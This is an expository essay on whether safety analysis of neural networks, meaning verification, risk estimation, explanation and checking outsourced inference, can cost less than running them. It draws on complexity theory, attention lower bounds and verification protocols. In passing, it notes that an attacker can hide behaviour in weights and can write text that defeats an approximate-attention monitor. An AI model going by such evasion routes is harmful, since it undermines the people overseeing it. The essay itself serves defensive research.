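# Whether safety analysis of a neural network can cost less than running it

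## Forward passes, safety questions and conditional lower bounds

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by simple arithmetic on a large table of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Running the program once, on one input, is called a forward pass, and the size of the table directly determines how much computation it takes. The goal of safety analysis is something other than the output, such as a proof that the network never gives a dangerous answer or an estimate of how often it does. No similar rule gives the computation these analyses need. Some take about as much as a forward pass, while others seem to need more than all the computing power that exists. The main way to tell them apart is computational complexity theory, the study of how many steps it takes to solve a problem. In October 2026,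 several of the assumptions it relied on for this purpose turned out to be false.

### The cost of a forward pass

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. A layer of such a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is the function max(0, t), called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network is a stack of these layers, usually with no ReLU after the final one. In a dense layer, every input feeds every output, so a layer with n inputs and n outputs has n² weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and about one addition, so the layer requires about 2n² operations, or about two million when n is 1,000. The constants and the ReLU add only about 2n more.

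By the same count, a dense language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one), so a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token. This leaves out comparing the token with earlier ones, which takes more operations as the text gets longer. For a language model, "forward pass" will mean the evaluation for one token. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard*, count operations in the standard model, the word-RAM, where arithmetic takes one step on numbers that fit in one memory cell and more steps on longer numbers.

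Reading the weights of an n × n dense layer takes n² steps, half as many as a forward pass. An analysis that takes much less computation than one forward pass must therefore leave most of the weights unread or reuse earlier work. Leaving weights unread is risky if the question is about exact behaviour, because the analysis would return the same answer if someone changed an unread weight. Reuse is more promising, since reading the weights once takes a two-thousandth of the 2,000n² operations needed to run the layer on 1,000 inputs.

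### Four questions about one network

A hospital might use a small ReLU network that takes a form of 100 yes/no answers and outputs a drug dose. Any dose above 10 milligrams is dangerous.

The easiest question is what the network does on this patient's form. One forward pass answers it.

A regulator might ask whether any form leads to a dangerous dose. Answering this question is called verification, and the obvious method is to try all 2¹⁰⁰ forms, which takes about 10³⁰ forward passes. Anyone who has a dangerous form can convince the regulator with a single forward pass, but there is no obvious evidence of comparable length that no such form exists.

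The hospital's insurer may care only about how often dangerous doses happen among real patients. Estimating that frequency requires a distribution over forms as well as a network. Sampling works well for common events, but *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that it can take on the order of 1/p runs for an event with probability p. A one-in-a-million overdose therefore needs about a million forward passes before it is likely to appear once.

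Finally, a nurse who sees a dose of 14 milligrams may ask which answers on the form, or which internal units of the network, are responsible. A common way to make this explanation query precise is to find the smallest set of answers that, held fixed, keeps the dose above 10 whatever the other answers are. There are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate sets, and checking one is a verification problem over the remaining answers. Explanations can matter even when the output looks fine. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls an input a "mechanistic anomaly" if the network does well on it for a different reason than usual. In the hospital, this could be a form for which the dose is correct but depends on which clinic printed the form.

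How much compute safety analysis takes in practice depends on how often it has to be repeated. Suppose verification takes as much compute as a million forward passes, and the hospital then uses the network a billion times. This is a one-off analysis, and its overhead, meaning the compute used for analysis divided by the compute used to run the network, is 0.1%. Using a second network of the same size to check every dose takes only one forward pass each time, but this per-run analysis has an overhead of 100%. One-off verification has to be repeated when somebody retrains the network, since a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

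### Why NP-hardness is too coarse

The best-known way to show that a problem is difficult is to prove it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on all inputs in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size). Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and Feischl and colleagues cite results showing that this remains true with a single hidden layer and strongly restricted weights.

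We can infer very little from NP-hardness about how many forward passes verification would take. Suppose verifying a network with n yes/no inputs took 2^√n forward passes. For the hospital's 100 questions, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 passes, which a laptop would finish almost at once. If it took 2ⁿ passes, the total would be about 10³⁰. Both growth rates are compatible with NP-hardness. Knowing that a task takes polynomial time is just as unhelpful. On one dense layer of width n, tasks that take n³ and 2n² steps are both polynomial, but at a width of 2,000 the first takes as many steps as a thousand forward passes and the second as many as one.

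### Fine-grained reductions

Fine-grained complexity is the branch of complexity theory that studies the exponents in running times. It starts from a few well-studied problems whose known running times people have failed to improve, and shows that other problems are also hard if these are.

The most important starting point is satisfiability. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". It is a k-CNF formula if every clause mentions at most k variables. The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses of a k-CNF formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps.

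A fine-grained reduction is a procedure that turns an instance of problem A into an instance of problem B, with bounds on the new instance's size and the conversion time. If those bounds are tight enough, an algorithm that beats a certain running time on B would give one that beats the presumed best running time on A. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, works through the classic example, a reduction from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors. The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of 0/1 vectors, whether there is one vector in each list such that the two never both have a 1 in the same position.

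The variables in the formula (x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁) can be split into an x half and a y half. Each assignment to one half has a vector with a 1 for every clause it doesn't satisfy and a 0 for every clause it does. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true satisfies the second and third clauses but not the first, so the vector is (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false satisfies only the first clause, so the vector is (0, 1, 1). The two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so together the two assignments satisfy every clause, and the formula is satisfiable.

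With N variables, each list has about q = 2^(N/2) vectors. Comparing all pairs takes about q² = 2^N steps, which is no faster than trying every assignment. An algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in q^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N). So if satisfiability needs nearly 2^N steps, Orthogonal Vectors needs nearly q². This is called a conditional lower bound. Researchers get such bounds for neural networks similarly, by encoding a formula as a network so that a fast enough analysis of the network would determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

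### ETH, SETH and #NSETH

Three hypotheses stand behind most of the conditional lower bounds for networks. All of them ignore factors polynomial in the size of the formula.

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH): there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(cn).
- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH): for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).
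- The counting hypothesis #NSETH: for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no nondeterministic algorithm computes the number of satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula in time 2^((1−ε)n).

A nondeterministic algorithm receives a hint and only has to check it. A bad hint may make it give up but must never make it output a wrong number. #NSETH is the hypothesis that even with the best hint, no such algorithm can establish the exact count much faster than a full search. Carmosino, Gao and colleagues, in *Nondeterministic Extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and Consequences for Non-reducibility*, introduced a related hypothesis, NSETH, about certifying that a formula has no satisfying assignment. #NSETH is the weaker assumption, since any algorithm that can certify a count can certify a count of zero.

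Until recently there were decent reasons to believe these hypotheses. The best general algorithms improved on 2ⁿ, but by less as clauses got longer, as SETH predicts. Feischl and colleagues quote a bound of roughly (2(1 − 1/k))ⁿ, which is 1.33ⁿ for 3-SAT and 1.8ⁿ for 10-SAT. Refuting NSETH would also prove a lower bound on the size of certain circuits, as *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) records, and such bounds are notoriously difficult to prove. One warning sign was that the strong hypothesis was already known to be false for checkers that receive a hint and may also toss coins, as Chen, Rothblum and colleagues noted in 2023 in *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*.

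All three hypotheses are false. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated October 26, 2026, announced a refutation of ETH, and Anthropic independently published another within days. For every fixed k, the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)). The exponent divided by n shrinks to zero as n grows, so no fixed fraction of the variables needs exhaustive search. The algorithms therefore refute ETH and SETH. They also refute #NSETH in the form above, because an algorithm given a hint can ignore it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

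*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods. The method embeds the formula in a family of related problems, one for each value of a parameter. At zero, the problem is the original one. At certain other values, it splits into nearly independent pieces, which take little computation to count separately. The result is a polynomial in the parameter, so computing it at enough of these easier values determines the result at zero.

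None of this makes the hospital's 100 questions easier to check. Dias and Lima treated the constant hidden in the O(·) as an unknown and found that, if it were 3, the general bound would beat brute force only beyond about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also extracted the constants from OpenAI's sharper proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof doesn't guarantee any gain over brute force until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Later versions may do better.

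The algorithms also don't carry over to every problem that can be translated into satisfiability. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses graph problems whose solution must be connected. A natural encoding of connectivity takes about n log n variables, and with that many the new bound is no longer subexponential in n. A similar obstacle arises for neural networks, because a direct encoding needs at least one variable per hidden unit, and there are usually many more hidden units than the number of variables these algorithms can handle efficiently.

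### What a SETH-based bound is worth now

A theorem of the form "assuming SETH, no algorithm does this quickly" is still correct if SETH is false, but it rules nothing out. The reduction in its proof still shows that a fast analysis would give a fast satisfiability algorithm, which we now have anyway. That doesn't mean a fast analysis exists, because these reductions go only one way, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (Chukhin, 2026) stresses. Each bound needs a new premise, and which premise is suitable depends on how the reduction works.

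Lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form if we assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) instead. SH dates from 1990, and the new algorithms do not refute it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. If a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that solve instances of size L in time 2^(L^(1/b − ε)). When b = 1, a bound that excluded time 2^o(L) under ETH excludes time 2^(L^(1−ε)) under SH. This difference hardly matters when the question is whether an analysis could take little compute.

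Bounds that rested on SETH are more vulnerable because they usually depend on the exact exponent. SH allows for a satisfiability algorithm that takes 2^(N/log N) steps, so the split into two lists gives no useful bound on Orthogonal Vectors. To get one, researchers have to assume something closer to the bound they want to prove.

| Assumption still open | What it rules out | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | CNF satisfiability on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for every ε > 0 | Exponential bounds, with a small loss in the exponent |
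| CNF-SAT hypothesis, clauses of any length | Time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses, for every ε > 0 | Bounds close to exhaustive search, if the reduction tolerates long clauses |
| Orthogonal Vectors conjecture | For every ε > 0, time q^(2−ε) on lists of q vectors of dimension c log q, for some constant c depending on ε | Exact polynomial bounds, such as quadratic time |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | Finding k mutually linked points among n in time F(k)·n^c, for any computable F and constant c | Searches for a small set |

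The last row comes from Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, who re-proves a number of old ETH bounds under that row's assumption. Zhou uses another substitute for SETH, which Fang, Li and colleagues proposed. It concerns a special family of formulas whose clauses slowly lengthen as the number of variables grows.

The conjectures that haven't been refuted probably deserve less trust than SETH had a year ago. The main evidence for the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that decades of attempts to refute it have failed, and the evidence for SETH was of the same kind. Chukhin reports that the conjecture about 3SUM (whether three of n given integers sum to zero) was also refuted in the same month, by an algorithm that runs in time n^1.9992. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) removed the basis of a further set of lower bounds. Orthogonal Vectors does have some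 evidence besides failed attempts. Chukhin proves, without any hypothesis, that constant-depth circuits, a weak model of computation, can't do much better on it than exhaustive search when the dimension is a large enough power of log q.

Verification and estimation are closer in difficulty here than they look. *Fine-grained reductions from approximate counting to decision* (2017) proves that ETH is false if and only if randomised algorithms can approximate the number of satisfying assignments of k-SAT formulas in subexponential time. However, the approximation is relative to the true count, so the algorithm must detect even a single satisfying assignment among 2ⁿ possibilities. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point is a much weaker requirement.

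### Worst case, average case and smoothed case

The hypotheses above all concern the worst case. A worst-case guarantee holds for every network of a given size, including networks that no training run would produce, such as one built by hand to encode a difficult formula. An average-case guarantee holds for a typical network from a stated distribution, such as independent Gaussian weights.

A problem can be much easier on random inputs than in the worst case. If every entry in an Orthogonal Vectors instance is chosen by a coin flip, two vectors both have a 1 in a given place with probability 1/4, so they are orthogonal in dimension d with probability (3/4)^d. With q vectors in each list and d = 10 log₂ q, the expected number of orthogonal pairs is about q^(−2.15). An algorithm that answers "no" without reading its input is therefore almost always right, even though the problem may well need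 quadratic time in the worst case. Hardness on average requires a more careful choice of instances. For example, *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) uses a version of the problem rewritten as arithmetic.

Smoothed analysis falls between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks any network, a little random noise is added to every weight, and the guarantee concerns the average amount of computation over that noise. If this average is low whichever network the adversary picks, the hard networks are isolated, in the sense that a small random change to the weights of any one of them usually produces an easy network. With very little noise the guarantee approaches a worst-case one, and with a great deal of noise the adversary's choice stops mattering.

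Trained networks fit none of these descriptions well. Their weights are far from random, so an algorithm that works on Gaussian weights may fail on them. They are also not usually built to frustrate analysis, so a worst-case bound may overstate the computation needed to analyse them. The worst case is relevant, however, when an attacker has hidden a behaviour in the weights, because the attacker can choose where to hide it.

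## Predicting or differentiating a single run

No general method can find the hospital's dose for one form with much less computation than a forward pass, although particular networks allow it. With two or three times the computation of a forward pass, the hospital can also learn how fast the dose changes with each of the 100 answers.

### Shortcuts to the output

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules out a general method for predicting a program's output much faster than running it. The theorem states that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n² steps but not in n, where n is the length of the input. To see why no general prediction method exists, suppose a predictor could take any program with a yes/no output and a time limit, and find the output in far fewer steps than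 the limit allows. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. Since the predictor is fast, this program would finish within its limit, and the prediction about it would be wrong.

The theorem concerns programs with short code and long runs, so it matters less for a single forward pass, where reading a dense layer's weights is already half the work of running the layer. It is more relevant when a language model writes a long answer, because the model reuses the same weights for every token. If the model can carry out any program by writing down the steps, no general method can predict its last token in far fewer operations than it takes to generate the whole text.

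A monitor with more processors also probably has no general way to get a deep network's answer long before an ordinary pass finishes. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x", so a ReLU network can imitate any logic circuit. Evaluating logic circuits is P-complete, so if some method could evaluate every circuit in a number of parallel steps polynomial in the logarithm of its size, with polynomially many processors, then every polynomial-time problem would have an equally fast parallel method. Most complexity theorists doubt that every such problem does. P-completeness has no bearing on the total number of operations, which is proportional to the size of the circuit if you evaluate the gates in order.

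A particular network may still allow shortcuts. If a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix is the product of a 1,000 × 50 matrix and a 50 × 1,000 matrix, multiplying by the two thin matrices takes about 200,000 operations instead of two million. The factors need to be found only once. *Accelerating Attention with Basis Decomposition* (Zhao, 2025) used a related identity to rewrite part of a 16-billion-parameter language model. After four seconds of preparation, that part ran 34% faster with almost no change in the model's performance. This speedup is useful, but it is only a constant factor.

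Running many inputs together can save more computation, at least in theory. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying an n × n matrix by n vectors together takes O(n^2.372) operations with the best known algorithm, compared with about n³ for one vector at a time. Nobody knows whether the smallest possible exponent, called the matrix multiplication exponent or ω, is greater than 2.

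### Attention

Attention is the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another. Every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. To update one token, the model compares its query q with every key k and computes the weight exp(q·k/d), where q·k is the sum of the products of matching entries. It then averages the values using these weights. For n tokens this requires n² comparisons, or ten billion for a text of 100,000 tokens, and a model repeats the step in many "heads". The queries, keys and values together contain only 3nd numbers, so the time needed to read the input doesn't rule out a much faster method.

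A faster algorithm exists when the numbers are small. If d = 1 and qk is small, exp(qk) is close to 1 + qk + (qk)²/2, so the weighted sum of the values is roughly Σv + q·Σkv + (q²/2)·Σk²v. None of these three sums depends on q, so the algorithm can compute them once, in about n steps, and use them for every query. The same approximation gives the total of the weights, which the average also requires. The approximation is good at qk = 0.1, but at qk = 10 it gives 61 when the true value is about 22,000. Larger numbers need more terms, and therefore more sums.

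Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), found where this stops working. They took d proportional to log n and let B be the largest entry allowed in the queries and keys. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), their algorithm takes a nearly linear n^(1+o(1)) steps, and its error shrinks like a power of 1/n. Once B reaches a large enough multiple of √(log n), SETH implies that no algorithm can guarantee such accuracy in n^(2−δ) steps, for any fixed δ > 0. The proof treats the queries and keys as two lists of points. Nearby points get the largest weights, so a fast attention algorithm could also quickly find a nearly closest pair, which takes close to n² steps if SETH is true.

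This left open whether a rough approximation could be fast. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can't, again under SETH. If values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always outputs 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, and any better guarantee over all inputs takes nearly quadratic time. The proof adds dummy keys whose weights fall between those of close and distant pairs, and sets the values to 1 for real keys and 0 for dummies. The output is then near 1 if the query has a close partner and near 0 otherwise, so even a crude approximation can distinguish the two cases.

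Haverbeck and colleagues ruled out handling a new query in n^(1−δ) steps with a nontrivial guarantee, even after any polynomial amount of preprocessing of the keys. They also ruled out finding a small set of keys that receives a fixed share of the attention, even when a single key is certain to receive that much. Saha and colleagues proved that a full transformer with L layers and H heads per layer takes LHn^(2−o(1)) steps, so computing every head separately is essentially optimal.

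Since SETH is false, the bounds for a single head now require assuming directly that no fast algorithm finds nearly closest pairs. Saha and colleagues' bound also follows from a three-list version of the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. The task in that version is to choose one vector from each list so that no position has a 1 in all three vectors. The refutation of SETH does not refute this version.

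In practice, the gap between the worst case and ordinary text probably matters more. *Support Basis* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) reports that real models rarely have the small entries that Alman and Song's algorithm requires. But Haverbeck and colleagues point out that approximate methods can work well on typical inputs, and their theorem doesn't exclude guarantees for inputs with a known structure. A monitor that uses approximate attention could still fail on text that an attacker wrote to defeat it.

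### Going backward through a layer

Let F be a single number that the network outputs, such as the dose. The derivative of F with respect to an input is the rate at which F changes as that input changes, and the gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs. Backpropagation, the method used in training, computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass. Estimating the gradient by changing each input slightly and running the network again would take 101 forward passes for the hospital's 100 questions.

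A dense layer with n inputs x and weights W computes the sums z = Wx + b and the outputs y = max(0, z). When the backward sweep reaches this layer, we already know the derivative gⱼ of F with respect to each output yⱼ. The ReLU passes changes through unmodified if zⱼ is positive and blocks them otherwise, so the derivative hⱼ with respect to zⱼ is gⱼ in the first case and 0 in the second. Input xᵢ affects each zⱼ at a rate equal to the weight Wⱼᵢ, so the derivative of F with respect to xᵢ is the sum of Wⱼᵢhⱼ over all j. Computing this for every input is another multiplication by W, with its rows and columns exchanged.

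| Step | What it computes | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | z = Wx + b, then y = max(0, z) | about 2n² |
| Back through the ReLU | hⱼ = gⱼ if zⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | about n |
| Back to the inputs | Σⱼ Wⱼᵢhⱼ for each i | about 2n² |
| Back to the weights | hⱼxᵢ for each weight Wⱼᵢ | n² |

Computing the derivatives for all n inputs therefore brings the total to about 4n² operations, the equivalent of two forward passes. Adding the derivatives for all n² weights brings it to about 5n², or two and a half passes. These ratios are the same for every layer, so they also hold for a stack of layers, however many inputs the network has. The backward sweep also gives a derivative for every hidden unit, which some methods use to attribute an output to internal parts of the network. A probe (a small classifier that reads the hidden units' values) needs only the forward sweep.

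This is an example of the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe and the name to Andreas Griewank. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version for rational functions in 1983. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extended it to programs that contain ReLUs. It showed that computing a function and its gradient together takes at most 5 times as many steps as computing the function alone, if every elementary operation counts as one step. Addition and multiplication are among the operations that reach this maximum, because the operation itself takes one step and the backward pass requires a multiplication and an addition for each of its two inputs.

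Other sources give other constants, partly because they count different things. Baur and Strassen's was 3, but *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a usual range of 2 to 3 when all operations are counted.

The method needs more memory because the backward sweep uses values from the forward sweep. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. A dense layer needs much less, about n stored values for its 2n² operations. A program can also save memory by recomputing some values instead of storing them.

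The cheap gradient principle doesn't guarantee a fast approximation of attention's gradient, because Alman and Song's fast algorithm only approximates attention, and two functions can be very close while their slopes differ greatly. Their later paper, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Gradient Computation for Training Large Language Models*, gives a separate algorithm for the gradient of one attention layer. This algorithm runs in nearly linear time when B grows more slowly than √(log n). The paper also proves that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm exists when B grows faster. *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* extends the fast algorithm to complete transformers.

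Saha and colleagues used the principle to prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on SETH or any similar conjecture. They considered transformers that represent each token with n numbers, where n is the length of the text. They built one whose heads' outputs add up to a single number, and whose gradient contains the answers to LH separate n × n matrix multiplications. Computing the gradient takes only a constant factor more operations than running the transformer, so running it can't take far fewer operations than those multiplications. This gives a lower bound of LHn^(ω−o(1)) operations if ω > 2, for any method that uses only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms.

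### Where derivatives stop being cheap

Each backward sweep of backpropagation computes the gradient of a single number. If a language model scores 100,000 possible next tokens, getting the gradient of every score can take 100,000 sweeps.

Second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, have the same problem, because the gradient of a function with n inputs has n outputs. One combination of them can still be computed by multiplying the gradient entry by entry by a fixed list of numbers v, adding up the results, and differentiating the sum, which takes at most as much compute as about 5 × 5 = 25 forward passes. The full table of second derivatives requires about n such computations. For the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, the table has about 5 × 10²¹ entries, and writing them down would take as many steps as tens of billions of forward passes.

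Second derivatives with respect to the inputs wouldn't help the hospital anyway. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so its slope changes only where two pieces meet, and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

Suppose the hospital's network computes the dose in milligrams as 4 + 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are two answers on the form, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both answers are yes, the dose is 24, which is above the danger limit of 10. If both are no, the dose is 4 and its gradient is zero. That gradient is correct, since small changes to x₁ and x₂ don't change the dose there. But a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to one input, and no other yes/no form is that close.

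If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the expression inside the max is exactly zero. Raising x₂ increases the dose at a rate of 20, while lowering it changes nothing, so the dose has no derivative with respect to x₂ at this point. Software typically uses 0 as the slope of a ReLU at zero, which can give a wrong answer even when a derivative exists. For example, max(0, t) − max(0, −t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation with this convention returns 0 at t = 0. Inputs drawn from a continuous distribution almost never land on such a point, but yes/no inputs combined with round-number weights easily can.

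An exact treatment would use the Clarke subdifferential, which is the set of all gradients that occur arbitrarily close to the point, together with their averages. For the dose at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the slopes for x₂ in this set run from 0 to 20. Bolte and colleagues proved that finding two different members of the set, or the only member if there is just one, is NP-hard, even for programs that use only additions, subtractions and ReLUs, with every number equal to −1, 0 or 1. Deciding whether such a program has a derivative at a given input is also NP-hard. If k units are exactly at zero, small moves in different directions can switch on up to 2ᵏ combinations of them, and the derivative exists only if all the resulting slopes agree.

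## Checking a claimed output without recomputing it

Suppose the hospital pays a cloud company to run its network. The company returns a dose, and the hospital wants to know whether the dose came from the network it chose. No general method finds the dose with much less work than a forward pass, but checking a dose that someone else has already computed can take a tiny fraction of that work. This reduction is proven, even for worst-case networks.

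Such a check confirms only that the network produced the claimed output. If the network outputs a dangerous dose of 14 milligrams, that output will still pass. The check protects the hospital from a careless or dishonest company. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that customers of a hosted language model can't tell whether the company used a different model, rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised or cut the answer short. This matters for safety because a proof that one network behaves well on every input gives no assurance if the company runs another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of correct inference could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

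### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds found the basic method in the 1970s. Suppose a dense layer has n = 4,096 inputs and as many outputs, and the company claims that multiplying the inputs x by the weights W gives the outputs y. Recomputing Wx takes 2n² operations, or about 33.5 million.

Before sending out any work, the hospital picks a secret list r of 4,096 random numbers and computes s = rW, the sum of the rows of W, each multiplied by the matching entry of r. This takes about as much work as running the layer once, but the hospital only has to do it once for these weights. It then compares r·y with s·x for every claimed y. If y = Wx, the two numbers are equal, because r·(Wx) = (rW)·x. Computing each number takes about 2n operations, so the whole check takes about 4n, or 16,384, which is about 2,000 times fewer than recomputing the layer.

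Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). The correct y is (16, 39). With r = (3, 7), the hospital gets s = (27, 31), and r·y and s·x both equal 321. If the company claims (17, 39), r·y is 324 and the hospital catches the error. But if the company claims (23, 36), r·y is 321 again and the wrong answer passes. The company could choose such an answer on purpose if it knew r, so r has to stay secret.

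The company doesn't know r, so it can only guess which wrong answers would pass. Suppose all arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a prime p, and let e be the difference between the claimed y and the true one. A wrong answer passes only if r·e = 0. If the third entry of e is nonzero, for example, then for any given values of r's other entries, exactly one of the p possible values of r's third entry makes r·e zero. The probability that a wrong answer passes is therefore 1/p, or about one in two billion for a prime near 2³¹. The hospital can keep using the same r. Even if the company learns the verdict every time, the probability that any of its first q wrong answers passes is at most q/p. These bounds don't depend on an unproven hypothesis, so the refutation of SETH doesn't affect them.

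To check a whole network, the hospital asks for every layer's y, checks it, then adds the constants and applies the ReLU itself. This takes about 6n operations per layer. *Slalom* (2018) used a similar arrangement inside a single machine, where a secure but slow processor sends the multiplications to a fast, untrusted chip.

The speedup is smaller for attention, because it multiplies queries by keys and both change with every text, so the checker can't precompute anything from a fixed W. Freivalds' original check covers this case. To test whether AB = C for three n × n matrices, it compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, which takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. *VeriML* (2019) applied this form to network layers. In attention, the checker still has to read one score for every pair of tokens, so the check reduces the work only by a factor of about d, the length of each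 query.

### Rounding errors

Real models mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. With four digits, adding 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 1000, while starting from the right gives 1001. Different chips add in different orders, so an honest company can fail a test for exact equality.

One remedy is to accept small differences. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws the entries of r from a bell curve and repeats the check k times. The probability of missing an error is then pᵏ, where p depends on the size of the error and the machine's precision. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, using both theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors. But any tolerance lets some deliberate errors through, and small errors can have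 large effects. If two possible next tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, which may change every later token.

The other remedy is to run the model in whole-number arithmetic, which makes the check exact but changes the model. Solberg rebuilt a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

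The check also saves less time than one would expect from the number of operations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the matrix version of the check on three kinds of chip. The check's running time as a fraction of the multiplication's fell in proportion to 1/n, but the fraction was higher for 16-bit numbers, because modern chips have special circuits for large matrix products that the check uses poorly.

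### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' check requires the hospital to receive every layer's output and to have its own copy of the weights to prepare s. In an interactive proof, a powerful "prover" convinces a weak "verifier" by answering its random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published an interactive proof for layered computations in 2008, now called GKR. For circuits with a regular structure, the verifier's work grows roughly with input length plus the number of layers, and hardly at all with layer width.

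GKR is built on the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that if we add up g(a, b) = 2ab + a + 3 over the four ways of setting a and b to 0 or 1, we get 16. The verifier could add four numbers itself, but with 40 variables there would be about a trillion. The protocol gets rid of one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up over b only and sends the result, 4a + 6. The verifier checks that the values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16.
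2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, where 4a + 6 equals 26. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends g(5, b) = 10b + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 18, which do add up to 26.
4. The verifier picks a random b, say 7, where 10b + 8 equals 78. It computes g(5, 7) itself, also gets 78, and accepts.

A prover that claimed 17 would have to send a different line in the first step, since 4a + 6 leads to 16. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that point, the prover must still defend a false claim in the next step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives the general bound. With n variables, degree at most μ in each, and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most μn/p. The verifier does about n steps of work and evaluates g once, while the prover does about μ2ⁿ steps.

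Each output of a dense layer, before the constants and the ReLU, is a sum of this kind, of weights times inputs. For 4,096 inputs, the sum-check takes 12 rounds, because 2¹² = 4,096. At the end, the verifier needs one number that depends on all the layer's inputs. It treats this number as a new claim about the previous layer and runs another sum-check on that claim, rather than computing the number itself. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes this layer-by-layer process for a transformer. The process ends at the network's original input, which the verifier already has.

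The verifier also needs one number that depends on all 16.8 million weights, and computing it directly would mean reading every weight. One such number is enough for a whole batch of inputs, so using a large batch reduces the work per input. Alternatively, the prover can supply the number and prove that it matches a commitment published in advance, which is a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents the prover from changing them later.

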